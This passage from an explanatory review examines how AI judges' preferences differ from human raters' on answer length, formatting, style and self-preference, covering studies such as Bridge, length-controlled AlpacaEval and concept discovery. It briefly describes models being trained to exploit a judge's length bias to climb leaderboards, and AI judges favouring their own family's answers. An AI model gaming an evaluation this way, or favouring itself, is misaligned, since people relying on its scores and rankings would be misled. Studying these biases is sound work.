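P(B wins) = 1 − σ(α₂ − Zʰ)

The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into a probability. The cutoffs α₁ and α₂ set how strong a preference must be to count as a win rather than a tie. Ratings from 1 to 5 work the same way, with four cutoffs.

The judge's verdicts follow the same formulas, with the judge's own cutoffs and its own hidden score, Zˡ. One equation connects the two scores:

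Zˡ = βZʰ + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Each X is a feature, such as the difference in length between the two answers. β measures how strongly the judge's score responds to what people value, and each γ is the extra weight the judge gives to one feature. If the γ for length is positive, the judge gives length more weight than people do, and if it is negative, less. If it is zero, length can still affect the judge's score, but no differently from anything else people value.

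Nobody can observe Zʰ directly, so the researchers work backwards from the judge:

1. They find the probability that the judge gives each verdict. They either read it from the model's output probabilities or ask for 50 verdicts and count.
2. They look for the scores Zˡ and the cutoffs that best reproduce those probabilities. With only two possible verdicts, Zˡ is simply the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).
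3. They rearrange the equation to Zʰ = (Zˡ − γX) / β, put this into the formulas for human verdicts, and choose the values of α, β and γ that make the actual human verdicts most likely.

Suppose there are no ties, the human cutoff is 0, and the only feature is how much longer answer B is than answer A. Then two groups of pairs are enough to find β and γ.

| | Judge picks B | Zˡ | People pick B | Zʰ |
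|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 73% | 1.0 | 78% | 1.25 |
| B longer by one unit | 50% | 0 | 62% | 0.5 |

In the first row X is 0, so 1.0 = β × 1.25 and β is 0.8. In the second row X is 1, so 0 = 0.8 × 0.5 + γ and γ is −0.4. People lean towards the longer answer when the judge is undecided, so this judge undervalues length.

To test whether γ differs from zero, researchers divide the estimate by its standard error. If the true γ were zero, this ratio would fall beyond ±1.96 only about 5% of the time in a large sample. With a standard error of 0.1, the ratio here is −4, and the chance of a ratio at least that far from zero would be about 0.00006 if the true γ were zero. With a standard error of 0.3, the ratio is −1.33, which could easily occur by chance.

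Maia Polo and colleagues applied this to six judges, using 2,780 rated answers from the benchmark BigGen Bench and 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They began with 47 features. Software measured some of these, such as word count, and a language model scored others, such as creativity. After merging features that rose and fell together, they had 31 for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena.

Testing so many features would produce some false alarms, so the researchers applied a correction that limits their expected share among the significant results. Eleven features remained significant for at least one judge on BigGen Bench, and three did on Chatbot Arena. Length was among them on both.

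The features that failed the test may still matter. When the researchers repeated the BigGen Bench analysis on a random 10% of the data, without the correction, they detected only 14% of the effects that were significant in the full data. With half the data, they detected 60%.

### When Bridge can mislead

Bridge can attribute the gap only to features on its list. Suppose a judge undervalues completeness, with a γ of −0.6, and each extra unit of length comes with an extra half unit of completeness. If completeness isn't on the list, length will appear to have a γ of −0.3, even if the judge treats length exactly as people do. Because nobody edited the answers, Maia Polo and colleagues describe their estimates as associations, not causes.

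A test by Bridge's developers shows how hard it can be to separate the effects of different features. They used GPT-4o-mini's normal ratings in place of human ones, then told the same model to mark down answers with headers. Bridge estimated a γ of −1.01 for headers, with a standard error of 0.71, and −3.06 for lists, which the instruction hadn't mentioned. The model may have marked down lists too, or answers with headers may often contain lists.

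The assumption that effects are linear seems to matter less. In a simulation with true γ values of 1, the average error in γ stayed below 0.02 when the relationship was moderately curved, and rose to about 0.35 only when the curve was extreme.

A noisy judge may be a bigger problem. In Bridge's equation, the judge's score depends only on the human score and the listed features, with no error term. Real judges also misread some answers for reasons unrelated to any feature. Asking the judge 50 times doesn't help if it misreads the answer the same way each time. Such misreadings could make the judge appear to undervalue features that people like, though this is an inference from the equations, not a finding of Maia Polo and colleagues.

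Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, use ice cream sales to illustrate the general problem. Sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. In their simulated data, controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link between the two. Controlling for people's rough impressions of the heat left a false link 92% of the time, because those impressions only partly captured the temperature. Larger samples make such false findings more likely, since they make even a spurious link statistically significant.

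In Bridge, the judge's score corresponds to the rough impressions. Suppose people's score is Zʰ = X + U, where X is length, U is everything else they value, and the two are unrelated with equal variance. The judge's score is Zˡ = Zʰ + e, where e is random misreading with the same variance. This judge values length exactly as people do, so γ should be 0.

But the best prediction of the human score from the judge's score and the length is ½Zˡ + ½X. In Bridge's model, these weights would correspond to 1/β = ½ and −γ/β = ½, so β = 2 and γ = −1, and the judge now seems to undervalue length badly. (Fitting the model to verdicts instead of scores would change β but hardly affect γ.) More generally, if people give a feature weight a, the false γ is −a × var(e) / var(U). Features that people like would look undervalued and those they dislike would look overvalued, with the largest gaps for the noisiest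 judges.

The results from Chatbot Arena are compatible with this. GPT-4.1, probably the strongest of the six judges, had the γ estimate closest to zero for all three significant features. Its estimate for length was −0.54, compared with −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. But GPT-4.1-nano may just spread its scores over a wider range, which would move all its γ estimates further from zero.

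Researchers could check for this problem by adding noise on purpose. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) studied research interviews and used AI judges for some of its measurements. It added random noise to those measurements, tracked how the results changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no noise. The most important predictor stayed the same, but some smaller effects were no longer significant.

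Researchers can also run the regression in the other direction, as *Play Favorites* (2025) does when it predicts the judge's score from the human score and the answer's length. Noise in the human ratings then becomes the main problem, because it makes the judge seem to overvalue features that people like. If the judge still seems to undervalue such a feature, it probably does. In that study, judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the link effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

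### Automatic concept discovery

With Bridge, someone still has to write the list of features. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) extract the list from the answers in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. They combined three collections of human preferences and removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, where correctness would decide most verdicts. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash then each chose a winner in the remaining 27,734 pairs of answers. The judges agreed with people on 68% to 70.5% of pairs and with each other on about 82%.

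An embedding model first turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's captures how the two answers differ, but a reader can't interpret the individual numbers.

A sparse autoencoder makes this record easier to interpret. This small neural network compresses each difference into 32 features, only about four of which can be active at a time, and is trained to rebuild the original numbers from them. Because so few features can be active for each pair, the network tends to learn contrasts that recur across many pairs, such as answering a request versus refusing it. A feature's sign shows which answer is on which side of the contrast.

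To name each feature, GPT-5.1 looks at the five pairs on which the feature is strongest and describes what it seems to capture. GPT-5-mini then reads 100 other pairs and picks the answer in each that better fits the description. If its choices match the feature's signs more often than chance would explain, the researchers call the feature interpretable. This standard is fairly lenient, since by a rough calculation a description that matched about two-thirds of the 100 pairs would pass.

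Finally, the researchers measure how each feature affects the verdicts of people and of each judge. They fit

P(answer 1 wins) = σ(a + bD + cL)

where D is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, and L is the difference in length. They then calculate how much the predicted win rate changes, on average, when D goes from 0 to 1 and the length stays the same. Suppose a judge picks answer 1 in 55% of equal-length pairs when the feature is positive and 45% when it is negative, while people pick it 50% of the time in both cases. The change is 10 points for the judge and 0 for people, so the gap is 10 points.

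The largest gaps can point to differences nobody had thought to test. For example, all three judges, but not people, preferred concrete and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty. But the formula controls only for length, so if two features often occur together, the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. Researchers would need controlled edits to separate them.

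Wedgwood and colleagues also tried four other ways of extracting 32 features. Two of them used principal component analysis, an older technique that finds the directions in which data vary most. For each method, the researchers used the AUC to measure how well all 32 features together predicted a judge's verdicts. The AUC is the probability that the predictor ranks a random pair where the judge chose answer 1 above a random pair where the judge chose answer 2, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

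| Method | Interpretable features (of 32) | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder on the difference | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger sparse autoencoder, keeping the 32 most predictive features | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Principal components of the difference | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Network trained on the judge's verdicts, then sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
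| Network trained on the judge's verdicts, then principal components | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The features that people can interpret explain only a small part of the judges' behaviour, and people can't interpret most of the features that predict it well. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that verdicts depend on the differences between answers in complicated, nonlinear ways. The networks trained on verdicts also have the advantage of receiving the prompt as well as the answers. Unlike a method that uses only the difference between two answers, they can learn that a quality helps on one kind of question and hurts on another.

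A high AUC doesn't mean that a method explains why the judge disagrees with people, because the networks learn to predict the judge's choices, and people would have made most of the same ones.

The results also depend on what the human data measure. On legal and academic questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' preferences only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% expected by chance. The judge and the users may really rate answers that differently. But Reddit votes probably also reflect how early a comment appeared or how funny it was, so some of the gaps in this data may have little to do with the quality of the advice.

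## Do AI judges like long answers more than people do?

When researchers compared AI judges with people on the same answers, many of the judges rewarded length less than people did. The best-known complaint about AI judges is that they overrate long answers, but the earlier evidence didn't show that they liked length more than people do, only that they liked it.

### The padded lists of 2023

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each list without adding information, and the researchers put the new items in front of the old ones, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made every point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%).

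The study didn't ask people to judge the padded answers. The two weaker judges were probably wrong, since few readers want every point twice, but most long answers aren't padded this crudely. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), some judges that read images as well as text strongly favoured the wordier of two answers with the same meaning, though people might share this preference for length.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

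AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline model answer each instruction, and an AI judge (GPT-4 Turbo in the 2024 version) gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

AlpacaEval's developers at first made no allowance for length, because people had shown a similar preference for longer answers in the data they analysed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, longer answers became an easy way to climb it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports how much the win rate of GPT-4 Turbo changed with its instructions. The baseline was GPT-4 Turbo's own normal answers, so its normal win rate was 50%. This rose to 64.3% when it was told to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

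Their correction asks what the win rate would be if both models wrote answers of the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(tested model wins) = σ(M + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + D)

M is the tested model's overall strength relative to the baseline, and D adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function levels off, so extra length has little further effect once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdict. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

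Suppose a model's answers are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.92. The length term is then 0.92 × tanh(1) = 0.70. If M and D add up to −0.50, the model wins 55% of comparisons, since σ(−0.50 + 0.70) = 0.55. Without the length term, it would win 38%, since σ(−0.50) = 0.38.

The regression also includes a mild penalty on large values of φ to prevent gaming. Without it, a developer could cut short the answers that a model does badly on, and the correction would attribute the losses to length.

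With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places in AlpacaEval's ranking. Across 38 models, the correlation between that ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

That rise is the best early evidence that a judge liked length more than people did. If the judge and Arena's voters had rewarded length equally, removing its effect from the judge's side alone should have made the two rankings less alike. The improvement was fairly small, though, and its p-value was 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Also, nobody asked people to choose between the detailed and the concise answers. If people also preferred the detailed ones 64% of the time, the original win rate was right.

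### Judges and people on the same answers

Maia Polo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with Bridge, which estimates how much more or less weight a judge gives a feature than people do. Every judge they tested gave length less weight than people did. On BigGen Bench the estimates ran from −0.39 for GPT-4.1 to −0.83 for GPT-4.1-nano, compared with the −0.54 and −2.05 mentioned earlier for Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge, had estimates of −0.49 on BigGen Bench and −0.90 on Chatbot Arena.

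When people are evenly split between two answers and one is a standard deviation longer by the relevant measure, an estimate of −0.54 means that the judge picks the longer answer 37% of the time. The figure is 29% at −0.90 and 11% at −2.05. These percentages assume that nothing else affects the judge's choice and that it can't call a tie.

The wording of the prompt doesn't explain the result. On Arena pairs, the three open-weight judges had instructions to consider whether answers were concise. The GPT models leaned the same way, though their prompt didn't mention concision.

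Maia Polo and colleagues also split the Arena questions into technical and non-technical ones. They found no statistically significant gaps between judges and people on the technical questions, and suggest that the gaps arise mainly on subjective ones. That seems doubtful for length, because GPT-4.1's estimate was −0.60 on technical questions and −0.55 on the rest, and GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were −1.06 and −0.90. The technical group probably had too few questions for a significant result, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

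Bridge measures length by combining the numbers of words, characters, sentences and distinct words. It treats paragraphs and line breaks as a separate feature, which the judges on BigGen Bench seemed to give more weight than people did. Longer answers usually have more paragraphs, so this would offset part of the judges' lean against them.

The more serious worry is that noise in the judges' scores could produce the same pattern, as explained earlier. A study that measures the judge's and people's preferences separately therefore helps.

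### A separate regression for each judge

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) compares AI judges and people on the same answers, although its main subject is refusals. Pasch had two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge 49,938 pairs of answers that Arena visitors had also judged. He then ran the same regressions on each set of verdicts, controlling for the length of the rival answer and for refusals, which are short and unpopular and would otherwise exaggerate the effect of length.

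| Effect of one standard deviation of extra length | Arena users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in win rate (points) | +10.8 | +5.8 | +13.5 |
| Change in loss rate (points) | −9.1 | −3.9 | −12.2 |
| Share of ties on ordinary answers | 31% | 9% | 3% |
| Rough change in win rate with ties left out (points) | +14 | +5 | +13 |

GPT-4o rewarded length about half as much as users did, and Llama rewarded it somewhat more than users did. These gaps are much too large to be sampling error, since each length estimate has a standard error of 0.3 points.

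Users called far more ties than Llama did, which makes the two hard to compare directly. A tie counts as neither a win nor a loss, so frequent ties shrink the users' changes in both wins and losses. The last row roughly adjusts for this, using a calculation that isn't in Pasch's paper. It subtracts the change in losses from the change in wins and divides by twice the share of verdicts that weren't ties. For users, that is (10.8 + 9.1) / (2 × 0.69), or about 14. On this measure, Llama's preference for length is about as strong as the users', and GPT-4o's is about a third as strong.

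Noise can't easily explain GPT-4o's result. If GPT-4o preferred long answers as much as users did, about 60% of its verdicts would have to be random to shrink the effect this much. Pasch used the 2023 MT-Bench prompt, which includes an instruction to ignore length, and this may have contributed to the result. But Llama had the same instructions and still favored long answers about as much as people did.

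Neither regression accounts for answer quality, so some of these effects must come from longer answers having better content. The comparison between users and judges still holds because both saw the same content. But GPT-4o's smaller effect could come from giving less weight to extra detail rather than from penalizing extra words.

### Padding and completeness

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tried to separate those two possibilities. He built 50 pairs that each matched a short answer with a longer version by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was told to elaborate without adding facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the longer versions 178. Another 25 pairs matched a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.

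A judge that chooses by length alone should pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that chooses by content should pick the complete answers but be indifferent to the expanded ones or slightly disfavour them. The table shows each judge's lean towards length on the expanded pairs, which is the share of pairs where it picked the longer answer minus the share where it picked the shorter. Under the minimal prompt, the judge gave only a verdict and a reason. Under the detailed procedure, it scored five criteria, reasoned step by step and saw each pair in both orders.

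| Judge | Lean towards length, minimal prompt | Lean towards length, detailed procedure | Complete answer chosen, minimal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the minimal prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured the padded answers, GPT-4o favoured neither version, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers, by a net six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one. This is weak evidence that Llama and the Gemini models can distinguish complete answers from truncated ones, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100%. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4o and Claude, which favoured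 the longer answer when it contained more but not when it was padded.

As in Pasch's results, a large Llama model favored long answers more than GPT-4o did. But the detailed procedure made both GPT-4o and Claude lean towards the longer answers, so whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers can change with the procedure.

Soumik calls a preference for the expanded answers a bias because he thinks the two versions deserve a tie. But people didn't rate these pairs, and some readers may find a 64-word answer too brief and welcome 178 words that explain the same facts more fully.

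### Pairs that people called ties

In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) came closer to directly testing whether AI judges like length more than people do. They converted Chatbot Arena conversations into speech and asked audio models to pick the better spoken answer. When people had called a pair a tie and one transcript was at least five tokens (words or parts of words) longer, every model tested showed a statistically significant preference for the longer answer.

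A judge that prefers the longer answer when a person has called a tie doesn't necessarily like length more than people do, because one person's tie doesn't mean that people in general are indifferent. Suppose that on every pair, any voter has a 45% chance of picking the longer answer, a 25% chance of picking the shorter and a 30% chance of calling a tie. A second voter shown only the pairs that the first called ties would still pick the longer answer 45% of the time and the shorter 25%. A judge with the same taste would therefore look biased towards length. To rule this out, researchers would need fresh human votes on the tied pairs. The original voters had also read the answers as text, whereas the models heard them.

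Despite this preference for longer answers, GPT-4o-Audio's ranking of the systems correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. Manakul and colleagues point out that ties made up only about 20% of the data and that the longer answers didn't come mainly from particular models. A preference for length changes a ranking only if some models consistently write longer answers than others.

### Why the studies disagree

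Maia Polo and colleagues put their clash with AlpacaEval down to the unit of analysis. Bridge compares individual answers, while AlpacaEval's evidence comes from the ranking of whole models. A judge can reward length less than people do on most pairs and still place a long-winded model too high. Here is an invented set of 100 pairs:

| Why the longer answer is longer | Pairs | People pick it | Judge picks it |
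|---|---|---|---|
| It covers more of the question | 80 | 56 | 48 |
| Its model pads its answers | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| All pairs | 100 | 64 | 60 |

Across all pairs, people pick the longer answer more often than the judge does. But the model that pads its answers has a 60% win rate with the judge and 40% with people. Someone analyzing individual answers would therefore conclude that the judge undervalues length, while someone looking at a leaderboard that included the padding model might think the judge overvalues it.

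Something like this may have happened on AlpacaEval, where Dubois and colleagues found that the models that lost most from the correction were open models trained on preference feedback. This is consistent with their developers having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues call their own level of analysis the more direct and reliable one. That is true for measuring what judges and people prefer in a typical pair of answers, but a leaderboard also has to handle models whose developers are trying to raise their rank.

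The invented example also depends on what the extra length contains. People may reward added substance more than an AI judge does and also penalize repetition more, but a single length coefficient averages the two effects. None of these studies measured how people and AI judges respond to padding and to added substance in the same set of answers.

The preference for length also depends on the judge. On the same Arena pairs, GPT-4o favored longer answers much less than users did, while Llama favored them about as much as users did. A result from one judge or prompt is weak evidence about another.

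Differences between human raters probably matter too, but there is less evidence about them. Arena's visitors clearly liked long answers, so a judge has to favor length very strongly to exceed them. Editors paid to cut wordy prose would like length much less, and the same judge might seem too fond of it compared with them. Differences between raters can't explain why AlpacaEval and Bridge disagree, because both used Arena votes as the human standard. Bridge found a difference in the same direction on Arena and on BigGen Bench, where people scored answers on a five-point scale.

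### What a length correction should target

A correction meant to bring a judge closer to people should remove only the part of its length effect that people don't share. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing a feature both value could increase the disagreement. In Pasch's data, GPT-4o's length effect is 5.0 points smaller than the users', and setting it to zero would widen the gap to 10.8 points. To match the users, the correction would have to make GPT-4o favour longer answers more.

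In AlpacaEval's regression, this means subtracting the difference between two length effects instead of the judge's whole effect:

corrected log odds = judge's log odds − (φ_judge − φ_people) × tanh(ΔL / s)

AlpacaEval's correction is the special case in which φ_people is zero. In the earlier example, the judge's log odds were 0.20 and its length term was 0.70. If people's length term were 0.40, the general correction would subtract only the difference, 0.30, and the win rate would be 48% instead of 38%. If people's term were larger than the judge's, the corrected win rate would rise above the original 55%.

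Soumik's results give another reason not to assume that a weaker preference for long answers means better agreement with people. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, the detailed procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, while its preference on the expanded pairs went from slightly against longer answers to slightly in favour of them. Agreement and preference for length also both rose for GPT-4o, Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The procedure changed much else, including how often the judges called ties, so the shift in length preference may not have caused the gains, though it evidently didn't prevent them.

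Estimating φ_people requires human votes on answers like the ones the judge will see, and the estimate may not hold for a different judge, prompt or group of raters. The gain from using the estimate may also be modest. When Maia Polo and colleagues used a small set of human labels to correct their judges, most of the improvement came from recalibrating the scores without using length or any other feature.

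A public leaderboard may do better to remove the length effect completely, even if its judgments of ordinary answers then match people's slightly less well. People may prefer the longer answers among those that models write today, but a developer who trains a model to exploit that preference could make its answers much longer than anyone wants.

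## Which styles, and whose writing, do AI judges prefer?

Besides length, AI judges and people give different weight to what an answer emphasizes, how it is formatted and, in some cases, which model wrote it.

### Measurable plans, creativity and bold text

Wedgwood and colleagues found recurring contrasts between answers and compared how these contrasts affected the preferences of people, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Their length-controlled win-rate difference measures how much more often answers on one side of a contrast win than answers on the other side, if both are equally long.

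The judges tended to prefer answers that emphasize concrete, measurable processes, while people tended to prefer answers that emphasize flexibility. If someone asked how to settle into a new city, for example, the judges would tend to favor advice to join two clubs and set a monthly budget, while people would tend to favor advice to stay open to whatever turns up.

A second contrast was between personal growth, challenge and resilience on one side and emotions, empathy and spirituality on the other. Both people and the AI judges leaned towards the emotional side, the judges more so, by at least seven percentage points. Wedgwood and colleagues sum this up by saying that people value personal growth, but people favoured it only in comparison with the judges.

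The first result is more reliable, because random variation in verdicts pulls a win-rate difference towards zero but doesn't reverse it. The second could partly come from differences in people's tastes. Averaging over people would make any preference they share look weaker than the same preference in a single judge.

Maia Polo and colleagues found two more gaps on Chatbot Arena with their Bridge model. All six judges gave creative, engaging writing less weight than Arena's users did, and gave bold text more. When people are evenly split between two answers, GPT-4.1 would pick the one that is a standard deviation more creative 42% of the time (an estimated gap of −0.32), and the one with a standard deviation more bold text 56% of the time (0.25). For the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano, the percentages would be 22% and 68%.

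Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that many Arena visitors come to play with the models, while nobody told the judges to value creativity. That explanation fits the results on BigGen Bench, where people graded answers against detailed rubrics and neither feature stood out. People there gave more weight to a positive tone than the judges did, and four of the six judges gave significantly more weight to blocks of code than people did.

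Noisy judging, described earlier, might also explain the creativity gap, but it could explain the gap for bold text only if people disliked bold text.

### Reddit votes on legal and academic advice

Wedgwood and colleagues found a 30% agreement rate between GPT-5.1 and Reddit users on two forums, one for legal advice and one for academic advice.

Users of the legal forum seemed to like automated replies that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disliked them. GPT-5.1 also favored comments that clarified the facts or explained formal procedures over comments that suggested lawsuits or surveillance equipment. Its win-rate difference between these two kinds of comments was about 16 points higher than the users'. On the academic forum, users tended to prefer short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to prefer long, formal ones.

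Upvotes are a poor measure of quality. They reward funny or early comments, few readers of a legal forum can check the law, and nobody asks those readers to compare two comments.

But careless voting alone would lower agreement only to about 50%. At 30%, reversing GPT-5.1's verdicts would predict the votes fairly well, so users would have to be consistently rewarding things that GPT-5.1 marks down, such as brevity.

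Another possible explanation is that the labels for the preferred and rejected comments were swapped by mistake. A swap would turn an ordinary agreement rate of 70% into 30%, and users would seem to like the comments they had voted down. It would also explain the surprising popularity of automated replies. Wedgwood and colleagues don't discuss this possibility. Until someone checks the labels, these results are weak evidence that GPT-5.1 and Reddit users want different advice.

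### Charts and statistics in DSArena

*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about specialized work. On the DSArena website, users upload a dataset and a question. Two AI agents each write and run code to analyze the data and produce a report, and the user picks the better analysis without knowing which models made them. The users therefore know what they wanted and judge a complete piece of work.

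The researchers gave 500 of these comparisons to three AI judges. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the users on 66.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2% and MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6%. The table shows how often users and judges picked the analysis with more of each property, leaving out pairs that were equal on it.

| The chosen analysis had | Users | Average of the three judges |
|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
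| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| A shorter running time | 37.4% | 31.1% |
| More tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| More generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

Users favored reports with more figures or more pages much more strongly than the judges did, but their preferences for reports with more words or more tables differed from the judges' by less than three points. In their written explanations, the judges emphasized validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

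In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The judges picked the more correct report in 68% to 78% of these cases, while users picked it in 40.5%. The sample is small, and these percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast because the judges had decided which report was more correct.

Still, the judges sometimes had a good reason. In one comparison of reports on survival times, two judges praised a report for accounting for subjects whose outcome was still unknown, and for not treating a non-significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Both are good statistical practice, but the user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

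The disagreements also changed the models' rankings. Sun and colleagues ranked the 12 models separately by the users' votes and by each judge's verdicts on the same 500 comparisons. The rank correlation between the users' ranking and the judge's was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. A preference for charts consistently helps the models that draw more of them.

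Part of the difference between rankings must be due to chance, though. With 500 comparisons, each model appears only about 83 times on average, so a second group of users would also produce a somewhat different ranking. Sun and colleagues had only one vote per comparison, so they couldn't measure how different it would be. They also couldn't measure how often two users would agree, so the agreement rate of 66% to 67% has no human baseline.

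### Separating self-preference from quality

An AI judge that often picks its own answers may be right to do so. If a model writes the better answer to 70% of questions, a perfect judge will pick that model's answer 70% of the time, even if the judge is the same model. To measure self-preference, researchers therefore need an estimate of how often the model's answers are better that doesn't come from the judge itself.

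People's choices are one such estimate. Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models, its own family, 12 percentage points more often than people did. Part of this apparent preference for OpenAI's answers may be a preference for refusals, which GPT-5.1 favored more than people did. The feature for complying with an inappropriate or harmful request rather than refusing was active in about a quarter of the pairs where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and people didn't. It is hard to tell how much this explains, because only about four of the 32 features could be active for each pair, so an average feature would be active in about one pair in eight anyway.

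Some of the 12 points may reflect tastes that GPT-5.1 shares with judges from other companies. The three judges agreed with each other much more often than with people, so Claude and Gemini may also overrate OpenAI's answers. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, corrects for shared tastes by measuring how much more a judge favors a related model than people do, then subtracting the same figure for six control judges. After this correction, GPT-5 still favored GPT-4o-mini by 5.3 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 favored Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6.

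When all the judges see the same pairs, the people's figure cancels out of this subtraction:

(judge − people) − (controls − people) = judge − controls

The result shows that a judge favors related models more than other judges do. Whether this takes it further from human raters depends on how those other judges compare with humans. If they rate a related model 5 points lower than humans do, a judge that rates it 5 points higher than they do agrees with humans exactly.

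### Preference for the judge's own family

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily answer quality can distort the measurement. Four families of open models from 2024 judged one another's answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pair of families in both orders, and no model judged its own answers.

The obvious method is to compare how much support a judge gives its own family's answers with how much it gives those of the other three families. The alternative is to take one family's answers and compare how much support they get from that family's judge with how much they get from the other judges.

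| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Gap by the obvious method (points) | Gap by the alternative (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 0 | 8 |

As judges, Qwen and Yi favor their own families' answers equally once differences in answer quality are removed by comparing how different judges rate the same family's answers. Looking only at how highly each judge rates its own family makes Qwen seem heavily biased and Yi seem fair, because all the judges liked Qwen's answers and most disliked Yi's. The results of this simpler method had a correlation of 0.95 with how good each family's answers were, so it mostly measured quality rather than bias.

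The researchers also used 248 pairs where two human annotators agreed on a verdict to check whether quality explained the judges' extra support for models from their own families. They estimated the effect of a judge and a model belonging to the same family, with and without the human verdict in the regression. The coefficient was 0.382 with the human verdict and 0.370 without it, so the extra support doesn't seem to come from quality that people could also see, though the two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they labelled.

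Familiarity is a more promising explanation. A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text, and these probabilities were about twice as high on average when the text came from the judge's own family. Adding this predictability to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not call predictability the cause, since something else could make a text both easier to predict and more highly rated by the judge.

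Newer models also favor their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a panel that included Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked its members' answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average, including judges whose answers ranked near the bottom. This compares the judges with each other, so it doesn't show whose ranking a doctor would prefer.

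AI judges don't always favor models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large Gemma and Llama judges favored smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, respectively, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on a Qwen model than the other judges were.

### When a judge can't recognize the right answer

Some apparent self-preference comes from hard questions. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the correct solution, so when it picks its own wrong answer, it may only be guessing.

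Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges, mostly older models, favor their own answers or are guessing. They first measured how often a judge preferred its own inferior answer to a better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with an inferior answer from another model and asked again. A judge that is guessing should make the mistake equally often both times.

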